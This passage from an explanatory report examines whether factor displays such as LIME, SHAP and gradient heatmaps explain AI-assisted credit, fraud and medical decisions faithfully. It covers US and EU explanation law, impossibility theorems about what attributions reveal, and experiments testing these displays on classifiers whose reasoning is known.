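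The commentary's requirements for faithfulness are unusually strict. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. If the age of the applicant's car lowered her score, the lender must say so, even if she cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan, and may not substitute a more sensible reason that is false. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so she can learn from the notice what affected her score but not whether the lender's grounds were sound.

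A score is a single number, so the lender needs a method for extracting reasons from it. For a scoring system that awards points, the commentary describes two acceptable methods. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Or it can compare her with the average of all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 180:

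| Factor | Applicant's points | Average at or just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 52 | 2 | 72 | 22 |
| Debt relative to income | 30 | 40 | 10 | 42 | 12 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 46 | 26 | 44 | 24 |
| Recent credit applications | 40 | 44 | 4 | 46 | 6 |
| Total | 140 | 182 | 42 | 204 | 64 |

Suppose the lender gives an applicant two reasons. Both methods list the length of her credit history, but the first adds her debt and the second adds her payment history. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and the model and applicant are the same. But if she received the second notice, she might work hardest on her payment history, where she was only two points behind people who passed.

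An opaque model has no points table, so a lender may use a feature attribution method such as SHAP and report the features that lowered the score most. SHAP also measures an applicant against a reference group, and the choice of group can change the reasons in the same way. The commentary allows other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that issues Regulation B, wrote that a lender could not excuse itself by saying its algorithm was too complex for it to identify the reasons for a decision. The bureau also warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model. Lenders that use them must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for some models. A second circular, in 2023, added that lenders could not choose the closest reason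 on the bureau's sample form if it did not reflect the real one. The circulars interpret the duty to give reasons, which comes from the Act and Regulation B.

### The logic behind an automated decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision with legal or similarly significant effects is fully automated. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer a poor credit risk. Although the phone company made the refusal, the Court had held in 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another firm relies heavily on it.

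The Court decided that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, the company must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

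The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful, and the rejection of formulas means that it will be partial. The Court's suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, but the judgment gives no rule for choosing among several true ones. Still, a lender that hid the effect of gender, as in the example from Martens and colleagues, would struggle to show that it had explained the principles it actually applied.

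The Court tied the explanation to the customer's right to contest the decision. A partial explanation can be more useful for that purpose than it is to an operator, because a customer who learns that the score reflects an unpaid bill knows whether she paid it, while a loan officer who sees the same factor usually doesn't.

If a person makes the final decision and genuinely exercises judgement, the decision is no longer fully automated and this GDPR right may not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must explain the system's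 role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

Article 86 requires an explanation of the bank's decision, and the score may be only one part of that decision. A loan officer who refused an applicant because the score was low would have to say so. If she added a more respectable reason afterwards, her explanation would be plausible but not faithful to how she made the decision. The article requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful" and does not mention accuracy, although a false explanation could hardly be meaningful.

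BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 is unlikely to change much, because it covers only high-risk systems and the GDPR already provides an equivalent right.

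The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the article before then.

### How legal experts judged real explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked people who work on AI and law whether current explanation methods satisfy the GDPR. They built a case in which a bank uses an opaque model to decide on credit applications. They showed the experts several kinds of explanation, including SHAP values and contrastive explanations, which present similar applicants who got a different result. They collected nine valid questionnaires and held six interviews.

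The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. How compliant the experts considered an explanation depended closely on whether it would help applicants exercise their rights, for instance by contesting the refusal. The study also discusses a conflict of interest, since the bank chooses and produces an explanation that the applicant may want to use against it.

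Good-practice advice from European data protection authorities helps explain the complaint about missing information. As State and colleagues report, the authorities suggest that an organisation say which categories of data it used, why it considers them relevant, and how it built the profile. A SHAP chart does not explain why a bank should consider a feature at all.

The opinions of nine carefully chosen experts do not settle what the law requires or bind a court. But these experts read legal and technical material for a living, so if they struggled with the explanations, most loan applicants would probably do no better.

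### Who has to show that explanations work

Regulation B and the GDPR are not meant to improve an operator's judgement, so they do not require evidence of any improvement. A lender can comply with Regulation B by giving accurate reasons, even if its loan officers never look at them.

The FDA's exemption depends on the professional's judgement, but the FDA requires little evidence about that judgement. The agency does not review exempt software before sale, so the maker decides whether its product meets the fourth criterion. The FDA says developers may need to do usability testing "in some cases". Such a test could show that doctors find and understand the information, but it need not include any wrong recommendations, so it might not show whether doctors notice them. The exemption is based on the assumption that a doctor who can review the basis of a recommendation will not rely on it too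 heavily. The results of a 2023 trial with hospital clinicians counted against this assumption.

Software that does not qualify for the exemption can face a more demanding test. For programs that mark suspicious areas on medical images, the FDA has long recommended studies that compare how well doctors read the images with and without the software. These studies measure the effect of the whole product and do not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation.

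The AI Act requires providers to report the system's own accuracy. Articles 13 and 14 do not expressly require anyone to compare loan officers who see an explanation with those who see only the score. Article 14's requirement of effective oversight could support such a comparison, because oversight that never catches an error is hardly effective. Much will depend on the technical standards, since the law presumes that a system that meets them complies with the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, covering providers' quality management, had appeared by then, and the rest were still in development.

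## How factor displays are computed and what has been proved about them

A few algorithms produce most factor displays. LIME and SHAP are common for tabular data, as in credit and fraud, and gradient methods are common for images. Each reduces the classifier to one number per feature, so quite different classifiers can produce the same display. Several theorems establish how much a reader can infer about the classifier from those numbers.

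### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. For the order of two phones, it would go through these steps:

1. It describes the order as a list of simple items that can be present or absent, such as "new device" or "express courier". For a text the items are words, and for an image they are patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes a large number of altered copies, each with a random selection of items switched off.
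3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the score.
4. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real order.
5. It picks a fixed number of items, say six, and fits a linear formula to the scores, counting errors on the nearest copies most.

If *f(z)* is the classifier's score for a copy *z*, and *g(z)* is the linear formula's estimate, LIME chooses *g* to minimise the sum over all copies of

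π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(z)²/σ²).

Here *D(z)* is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls as that distance grows. The bars on the analyst's screen show the coefficients of *g*. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop, which is quick enough for a review queue. Explaining an image network took about ten minutes.

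LIME loses information at several of these steps. The list of items may not include what matters to the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. The tone covers the whole picture, so no selection of patches can represent it. The linear formula also cannot express an effect that depends on a combination of items. If the scores curve sharply even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear formula. The limit of six items then drops all the others, even if their combined effect is large.

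Somebody must also choose σ, and the choice can change the bars, as a worked example below shows. Because the copies are random, a second run may rank closely matched factors differently. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting a LIME explanation adds uncertainty of its own. Software can measure how well the formula fits the copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing this measure to the user, but a screen that shows only coloured factors omits it.

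### Shapley values

Game theorists devised Shapley values in the 1950s to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on the same idea, with features as the players and the score as the payoff.

The calculation starts from a base value, the classifier's average score over some reference group. It then reveals the features of the case one at a time, averaging over those it has not yet revealed. Each feature gets credit for the change in the average when its turn comes. The credit can depend on the order of revealing, so the method averages over all possible orders. For feature *j* out of *d* features, this gives

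φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of features that excludes *j*, |S| is the number of features in the set, and *v(S)* is the average score when only the features in *S* have the values of this case. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*. With 100 features there are more than 10³⁰ sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample or exploits the structure of a particular type of model.

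Lundberg and Lee list three properties an attribution should have. The attributions must add up to the difference between the score and the base value. A missing feature must get an attribution of zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its attribution must not fall. They show that only Shapley values have all three properties. This is a good argument for SHAP if those are the properties a reader needs, but none of them concerns what the classifier would do with a different input.

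The theorem also assumes *v(S)* is already defined, but someone has to decide how to calculate it. The result depends on the reference group, as the reasons did in the credit example. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and the group's average. Suppose a linear model adds 100 points for a new device. If 10% of all orders come from new devices, the bar for an order from a new device is 100 × (1 − 0.1) = +90. If the company uses the same model but compares the same order with those in the review queue, 80% of which come from new devices, the bar shrinks to +20.

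Lundberg and Lee define *v(S)* to account for correlations between features, but software often treats the features as independent because this is simpler. It then runs the classifier on combinations that never occur, such as an account opened this morning with four years of purchases. The classifier's scores for these impossible orders affect the bars shown for real ones.

The last step in computing the display is to keep only the top few factors. Suppose a classifier uses 200 features, the six on the screen add 120 points to the score, and each of the other 194 subtracts half a point. Together the hidden features cancel 97 of the 120 points, but none has a large enough effect to appear.

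### Gradient maps

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount. For an image, software can calculate the gradient of a label's score for every pixel and colour the pixels with the largest values. The resulting display shows only how the score responds to tiny changes. If the score for "fracture" is already so high that it has levelled off, the gradient may be close to zero at the fracture itself.

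SmoothGrad, a common variant, averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which also reflects the network's behaviour on inputs further from the image. It averages each pixel's gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real image. The pixel's attribution is that average multiplied by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. A black pixel doesn't differ from a black baseline, so its attribution is always zero, even if the network relies on that dark area. A white baseline could make the same area the most prominent part of the map.

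### Two classifiers with the same display

An invented example shows how much one number per feature can leave out. Two fraud classifiers, A and B, use only two yes/no features: whether the device is new and whether the address is unfamiliar. The features are independent, and each is equally likely to be yes or no.

| New device | Unfamiliar address | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
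| No | No | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Classifier A treats each feature as a separate ground for suspicion. B gives a high score when the two answers match and a low one when they differ. An order arrives from a new device with an unfamiliar address, and both classifiers score it 0.9. The Shapley value for the new device works out as follows:

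| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Base value, the average of all four scores | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average if only the device is known | (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.7 | (0.1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.5 |
| Average if only the address is known | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Credit to the device when it comes first | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Credit to the device when it comes second | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Shapley value, the average of the two credits | +0.2 | +0.2 |

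The two features are interchangeable in each classifier, so the address also gets +0.2. The analyst therefore sees a score of 0.9, a base value of 0.5 and two red bars of +0.2, whichever classifier the company uses.

Suppose she then finds that the customer has used the address before. A now gives 0.5 and B gives 0.1. If the device turns out to be familiar too, A drops to 0.1, but B goes back up to 0.9. B therefore gives the same score to a regular customer using her usual phone and address as it gives to this order. An analyst who knew that would have good reason to distrust B, but the display doesn't show it.

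LIME can fail in the same way. Suppose it tries all four combinations once each and cuts a copy's weight to a third for each feature that differs from the real order. The fitted coefficients are then 0.4 and 0.4 for both classifiers. For A they are 0.4 under any weighting, because A is linear. For B, if each changed feature multiplies a copy's weight by *r*, both coefficients equal 0.8 × (1 − r) / (1 + r). They fall to zero when all copies count equally and approach 0.8 when only the nearest ones matter. A user who doesn't know how the software set the weights cannot tell what a bar of 0.4 means.

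### What a bar implies about other inputs

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem shown by these two classifiers is general. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A complete method gives attributions that add up to the score minus the baseline average. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

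The theorem concerns a reader who wants to know how the score responds to changes in one feature within some range around the case. She has two possibilities in mind, for instance that the score rises with the feature or that it falls. She may use any rule to decide between them, but only on the basis of the attributions. Her rule's sensitivity is the lowest probability with which it recognises a rising model, taken over all the rising models she might face. Its specificity is the corresponding figure for falling models. The theorem states that

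specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is also the best that guessing can achieve. A rule that recognises every rising model with a probability of at least 0.8 will, for some falling model, answer "rising" with a probability of at least 0.8.

The theorem requires a feature that takes many values and a reference group that includes some cases outside the range the operator is asking about. It also requires a type of model flexible enough to behave in either way near the case and to follow straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models aren't. The two fraud classifiers illustrate the theorem, but it doesn't cover them because their features have only two values.

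The proof relies on the baseline. Suppose a classifier has one feature, the value of the order on a scale from 0 to 1, and all values are equally common in the reference group. If the order is at 0.5 and scores 0.5, completeness fixes the attribution at 0.5 minus the average score over the reference group. Two classifiers can both give the order this score, one with scores that rise between 0.4 and 0.6 and the other with scores that fall there. Their scores outside that range can be chosen so that each classifier averages 0.3, and both then show a bar of +0.2. In general, Bilodeau and colleagues show that any behaviour near the case can occur with any attribution. They use linearity to extend the construction from one feature to many.

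People draw inferences that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues quote researchers who studied eligibility rules for cancer trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival measure. In general, a value of zero doesn't imply that a feature has no effect, and a positive value doesn't imply that increasing the feature would increase the score.

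The theorem covers the worst case. Any way of reading the bars fails for some models, but a company's actual classifier may not be one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages, using curves of the form axⁿ − x, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution, and explaining each at x = 1. Under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the direction of the curve for between a quarter and a half of the models. In their experiments on trained neural networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients also mostly performed about as well as guessing.

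The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, because they are not complete. Gradients reliably show whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature, which SHAP does not. But a gradient does not help answer the analyst's question about the address, because replacing an unfamiliar address with a familiar one is not a small change.

### Useful advice and stable advice

A customer whose application has failed usually wants to know what to change. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no attribution method can guarantee, for every classifier, two properties that such advice should have, usefulness and robustness. An attribution is useful if it points towards a change that works whenever the customer can get the result she wants with a limited change. It is robust if it varies continuously,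 so that tiny differences between applicants never cause a jump in the advice.

One of their examples came from van Erven's failed attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. Imagine a program that accepts a portrait only if the person stands out from the background. Let *x* be the person's brightness minus the background's, and let the program's score be x². Suppose the customer needs to raise the score by 1 and can change *x* by at most 2 in either direction.

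If *x*, the person's lightness relative to the background, is above 0.75, only increasing it will work. If *x* is below −0.75, only decreasing it will work. In between, either change will work. A useful attribution must therefore be positive above 0.75 and negative below −0.75. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no advice even though either change would work. SmoothGrad gives 2*x* in this example, so it fails when the person is exactly as light as the background.

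The general theorem needs few assumptions. What the person gains must depend only on the classifier's output before and after the change. Some change in output must satisfy her, and at least one starting point must leave her unsatisfied if she does nothing. The input space must also contain a line segment longer than the largest change she can make. Then some continuous classifier exists for which every attribution method lacks at least one of the two properties. Adding one squared term to a linear model can be enough to produce such a classifier.

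The result also covers counterfactual explanations. A method that always finds the nearest successful change is useful by definition, so it fails on stability. Fokkema and colleagues describe a classifier that rejects everything inside a circle. From the centre, every way out is equally short, and two applicants just either side of it get opposite advice. The conflict disappears if the accepted inputs form a convex region, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. For other classifiers, software could list several options instead of one.

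The theorem implies that an analyst cannot conclude a display is broken just because two nearly identical orders come with different factors. Sometimes the display is broken, but one that gives useful advice would also have to change abruptly in some places.

### Correlated features and retrained models

Companies retrain their classifiers regularly, and the ranking of factors can change even when the accuracy does not. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that this is unavoidable when features are correlated and training can favour either of them. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments step by step.

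The theorem concerns three requirements for a ranking of features by overall importance. The ranking is faithful if it places one feature above another whenever the model relies more on the first. It is stable if it stays the same for every retrained version of the model. It is complete if it has no ties, a meaning unrelated to attributions adding up. The theorem's only condition is that for any two features in a correlated group, some version of the model relies more on the first and another relies more on the second.

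To prove this, suppose a ranking has all three properties. Since it has no ties, it must place one of the two features higher, say income above the debt-to-income ratio. Since it is stable, that order is the same for every version of the model. But one version relies more on the debt-to-income ratio, so the ranking is not faithful for that version.

The condition holds whenever training involves chance and treats two correlated features alike. If income and the debt ratio carry much the same information, a model can rely on either, and a random choice early in training may decide which. If the two are fully symmetric, each ranks higher half the time. A lender using a single model would then give a rejected applicant a reason that depends partly on chance, though the notice could still describe that model accurately. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

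Their remedy is to train about 25 models, average the attributions and report the correlated features as tied. This is more useful to someone who wants to know which features matter for a type of model than to an analyst with one score from one model, because the average may not match the model that produced her score. The theorem does not prevent a single fixed model from having a perfectly reproducible ranking. Caraker and colleagues argue that, on average, displays for individual cases vary at least as much between retrainings as overall rankings do. An analyst who has learned to interpret the factors from last year's model may therefore need to start again after an update.

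The paper is less reliable on earlier work. It describes the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that no method can satisfy both completeness and linearity, but SHAP does.

### A decisive feature with a score of zero

In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang use formal logic to criticise SHAP. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. Any other feature is irrelevant, because once the values in such a set are fixed, changing that feature cannot change the prediction.

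In their example, a college uses a decision tree to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up, from 0 to 7. The tree uses three features: whether she is an honours student, whether she comes from an urban household, and whether she studies humanities, arts or sciences.

| Student | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Any honours student | 1 |
| Not honours, arts, urban | 7 |
| Not honours, arts, not urban | 4 |
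| Not honours, humanities or sciences | 0 |

For an urban honours student in the sciences, the tree predicts 1. Her honours status alone guarantees this result, whatever her other features. Yet if all twelve combinations of features are equally common, her honours status has a Shapley value of 0, while her urban household has a value of +1/12 and her subject −1/2.

Honours status scores zero because its effects cancel when averaged over all the orders. If it comes first, it lowers the average prediction from the base value of 17/12, or about 1.42, to 1. If it comes after the student's subject, it raises the average from 0.5 to 1, because the tree predicts 0 for science students without honours. Marques-Silva and Huang then change the predictions for arts students without honours from 7 and 4 to 3 and 2. Honours status becomes the most important feature for the science student, although the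 tree's predictions for honours students stay the same.

SHAP divides the difference between this prediction and the average prediction among the factors. Honours status can raise or lower the prediction, depending on what is already known about the student, and here those effects cancel, so the value of 0 is correct by SHAP's definition. But a person who reads "0" next to honours status will probably conclude that it played no part, even though it was the only factor that affected this student's prediction.

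It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Marques-Silva and Huang examined every function of four yes/no features and found at least one kind of misleading score in more than 99% of them. None showed the extreme pattern of the college example, in which every relevant feature gets a score of zero and every irrelevant one gets a nonzero score. Most of these functions also don't resemble a classifier anyone would train. With the logical alternative, finding a guaranteed explanation can take a great deal of computation for a large model.

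### When a display is informative

Some displays could still support inferences despite these results. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what else a reader must know to draw them. They start with what the reader knows about the type of model, for instance that it is a decision tree. The score for a case rules out all the trees that would have given a different score. They call an explanation informative if it also rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the score alone would have allowed.

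By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Its values depend only on the classifier's overall average and on its scores for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the order being explained. A deep enough tree can isolate any other order in a tiny region and give it any score without changing the bars for the explained order. SHAP becomes informative if the reader knows that the tree has a limited depth. A tree with three levels of questions has at most eight possible outputs, so it cannot fit every pattern of scores, and the bars rule out some patterns.

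Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods. Gradients are informative only if the reader knows a limit on how fast the gradient can change. A counterfactual explanation is always informative if the software guarantees that it has found the nearest input with a different result, because every nearer input must then have the same result as the original. In practice, the software searches by trial and error and gives no such guarantee. Where one explanation is uninformative, any finite number of them is too. Better presentation cannot solve the problem, because the numbers don't contain the missing information.

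Additive models are the most favourable case. They sum a separate function of each feature, so no feature's effect depends on the others. SHAP then recovers each feature's actual contribution relative to its average contribution. If a yes/no feature is present in this case and in a share *p* of the reference group, removing it lowers an additive model's score by φ / (1 − p), where φ is the feature's SHAP value. For classifier A that is 0.2 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, which correctly predicts a score of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 with a familiar address. The same calculation for B also gives 0.5, but B's real score is 0.1. Because the two classifiers have the same bars, the analyst can safely use this calculation only if she has been told which kind of model produced them.

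Even with an additive model, a bar may not be enough to show how a feature with many values affects the result. The bar shows what this order's value of $1,800 contributes, but the reader can't tell what $1,700 would contribute unless she knows something about the shape of the curve relating order value to contribution. The designers could show her the whole curve. This supports Rudin's case for readable models, since the models whose bars are easiest to interpret are often those that an organisation could show directly. Günther and colleagues conjecture that useful explanations for every case are possible only if the model is already simple, and they prove one version of this for tabular data.

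Being informative is also a low standard. An explanation meets it by excluding a single pattern of predictions, which may have nothing to do with the operator's question. But an explanation that fails can still be a useful hint. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted messages into those about atheism and those about Christianity with 94% accuracy. For one message, LIME listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. The list did not prove that the classifier was faulty, but it gave the developers specific words to check in the data. "Posting" turned out to appear in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

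The theorems cover what can be inferred from the numbers alone. A display can still prompt an operator to use what she knows about the case, and experiments with people are needed to measure how often this happens.

### Asking the classifier directly

If the analyst wants to know what the classifier would do with a familiar address, the simplest method is to change the address and run the classifier again. For A and B, one such query returns either 0.5 or 0.1, which is enough to identify which of the two she is using. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same approach for other questions, which is to define the question first and then query the model until it is answered.

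They also prove how well it can work. Suppose a developer wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε. She tries *n* random values within the range and concludes that the model is sensitive if any of them changes the output by more than ε. If the model doesn't respond to the feature at all, she can never get a false alarm. If it does respond, the risk is that she misses the values where it happens. The proof therefore assumes a known limit *L* on how steeply the output can change, so that a large response cannot hide in a very narrow range. Her chance of detecting it is then at least

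1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ.

With *L* = 1, a feature change of 5% and an output change of 1%, the formula gives 92% after five queries. The number of queries needed rises sharply when several features vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray. The impossibility theorem for SHAP and Integrated Gradients still holds for models that satisfy a limit on steepness.

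A "what if" control on the analyst's screen would need far fewer queries, because she usually has one or two specific changes in mind. Its answers are exact for the inputs she tries, but without a limit like *L* she can't infer anything from them about other inputs. With 20 yes/no features there are more than a million possible orders, so she has to choose which ones to try, and a factor display could help. If she tried B on a regular customer's order with the customer's usual phone and address, the score of 0.9 would show her that something was wrong with the classifier. She could never have worked that out from two bars of +0.2.

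## Tests of factor displays on classifiers whose reasoning is known

Factor displays for opaque classifiers are hard to check because nobody knows which factors the classifier used. Researchers therefore build a classifier whose reasoning they know, or alter an existing one in a known way. They can then test whether the display marks the factors the classifier uses, and whether a person reading the display notices them.

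Without such a classifier, researchers may instead ask experts whether the display looks right. *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues, 2023) applied five heatmap methods to the same 100 melanoma images. Two dermatologists, who also co-wrote the paper, scored how well each map matched three signs that doctors look for: asymmetry, irregular borders and uneven colour. Full or partial agreement ranged from 84.6% to 93.6%. These figures measure plausibility, not faithfulness. The classifier had also labelled all 100 images correctly, so the scores don't show how the maps look when it is wrong.

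### Readable classifiers and snowy backgrounds

The paper that introduced LIME included several tests on known classifiers. In one, Ribeiro and colleagues trained small decision trees and linear models to sort reviews of books and DVDs into positive and negative. They limited each model to using ten words from any review, so they knew exactly which words mattered. On average, LIME's list of important words included more than 90% of them. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to simple models, but people can read those models without LIME.

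The husky-and-wolf classifier that Fleisher cites was also purpose-built. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, both before and after seeing LIME's explanations of the ten predictions.

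| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some students might have spotted the snow anyway. The task also favoured LIME, because snow is easy to see and plainly irrelevant to the species, and almost half the students had already suspected it. The students judged the classifier as a whole, as a developer would, rather than deciding whether to accept one recommendation.

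In another of the paper's experiments, online workers chose between two classifiers. One was the atheism-and-Christianity classifier, which scored 94.0% on its original test data but only 57.3% on a new collection of web pages. The other was trained on a cleaned version of the data and scored 88.6% and 69.0%. The workers saw explanations from both and were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world, even though it had the lower score on the original test data.

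### Randomised weights and labels

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Replacing the weights with random numbers erases what the network learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should look quite different afterwards. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several heatmap methods this way, randomising the layers one after another from the output layer back towards the input.

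| Method | What happened to the map |
|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM, which marks broad regions using the network's last convolutional layer | Changed substantially |
| Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network | Hardly changed |
| Integrated Gradients | Kept the object's outline, but the pattern of positive and negative values broke down |

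They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer, although the network had not learned to recognise digits in general.

The pictures that stayed recognisable in these tests resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any classifier. This matters because an outlined bird looks to an operator like proof that the network recognised the bird. In one series from Adebayo and colleagues, the bird remained recognisable in the Integrated Gradients map after they randomised several blocks of the network.

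Later work made the test look less decisive. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that a map of random noise gets an excellent score, because one sample of noise doesn't resemble the next. They also showed that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomized. If a network's lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot use the lake, whether their weights are trained or random, so it should stay blank in both maps. When they blurred parts of an image and measured how the output changed, guided backpropagation matched the network's behaviour better than plain gradients did.

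The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed the test. Researchers still run the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out one of the original similarity measures because of the problems Binder and colleagues found. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for the task.

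### Spurious features that nobody is looking for

The students who looked at huskies and wolves could see the snow in the photographs, but in practice a developer or operator may not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this harder case by planting spurious features in training images. In one dataset, they added a hospital's tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they used a pattern of stripes or a slight blur of the background.

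To check whether a classifier depended on the tag, they added it to X-rays of older patients and counted how often the prediction changed to "pre-puberty". They counted a classifier as dependent if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as clean if less than 10%. They then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of classifier, using a visual similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and above 0.75 for very similar ones.

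When the X-ray contained the tag, the heatmaps for the dependent classifier marked it fairly well. They scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, for similarity to an ideal map that showed only the tag. But the maps for the clean classifier, which ignored the tag, also scored between 0.46 and 0.61. On photographs of dogs, plain gradients gave the clean classifier a slightly higher score (0.76) than the dependent one (0.71). A bright patch over the tag is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

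The heatmap could not mark the tag on X-rays that had none. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to an unknown problem. The study's similarity scores alone do not establish this, because three of the four methods produced rather different maps for the two classifiers. But a user normally has only one classifier, and so has no second set of maps for comparison.

The paper also reports an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They looked at a dog-breed classifier's predictions and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had received a warning about possible spurious features. The table gives the median ratings.

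| Shown with the predictions | No warning, clean classifier | No warning, dependent classifier | Warning, clean classifier | Warning, dependent classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

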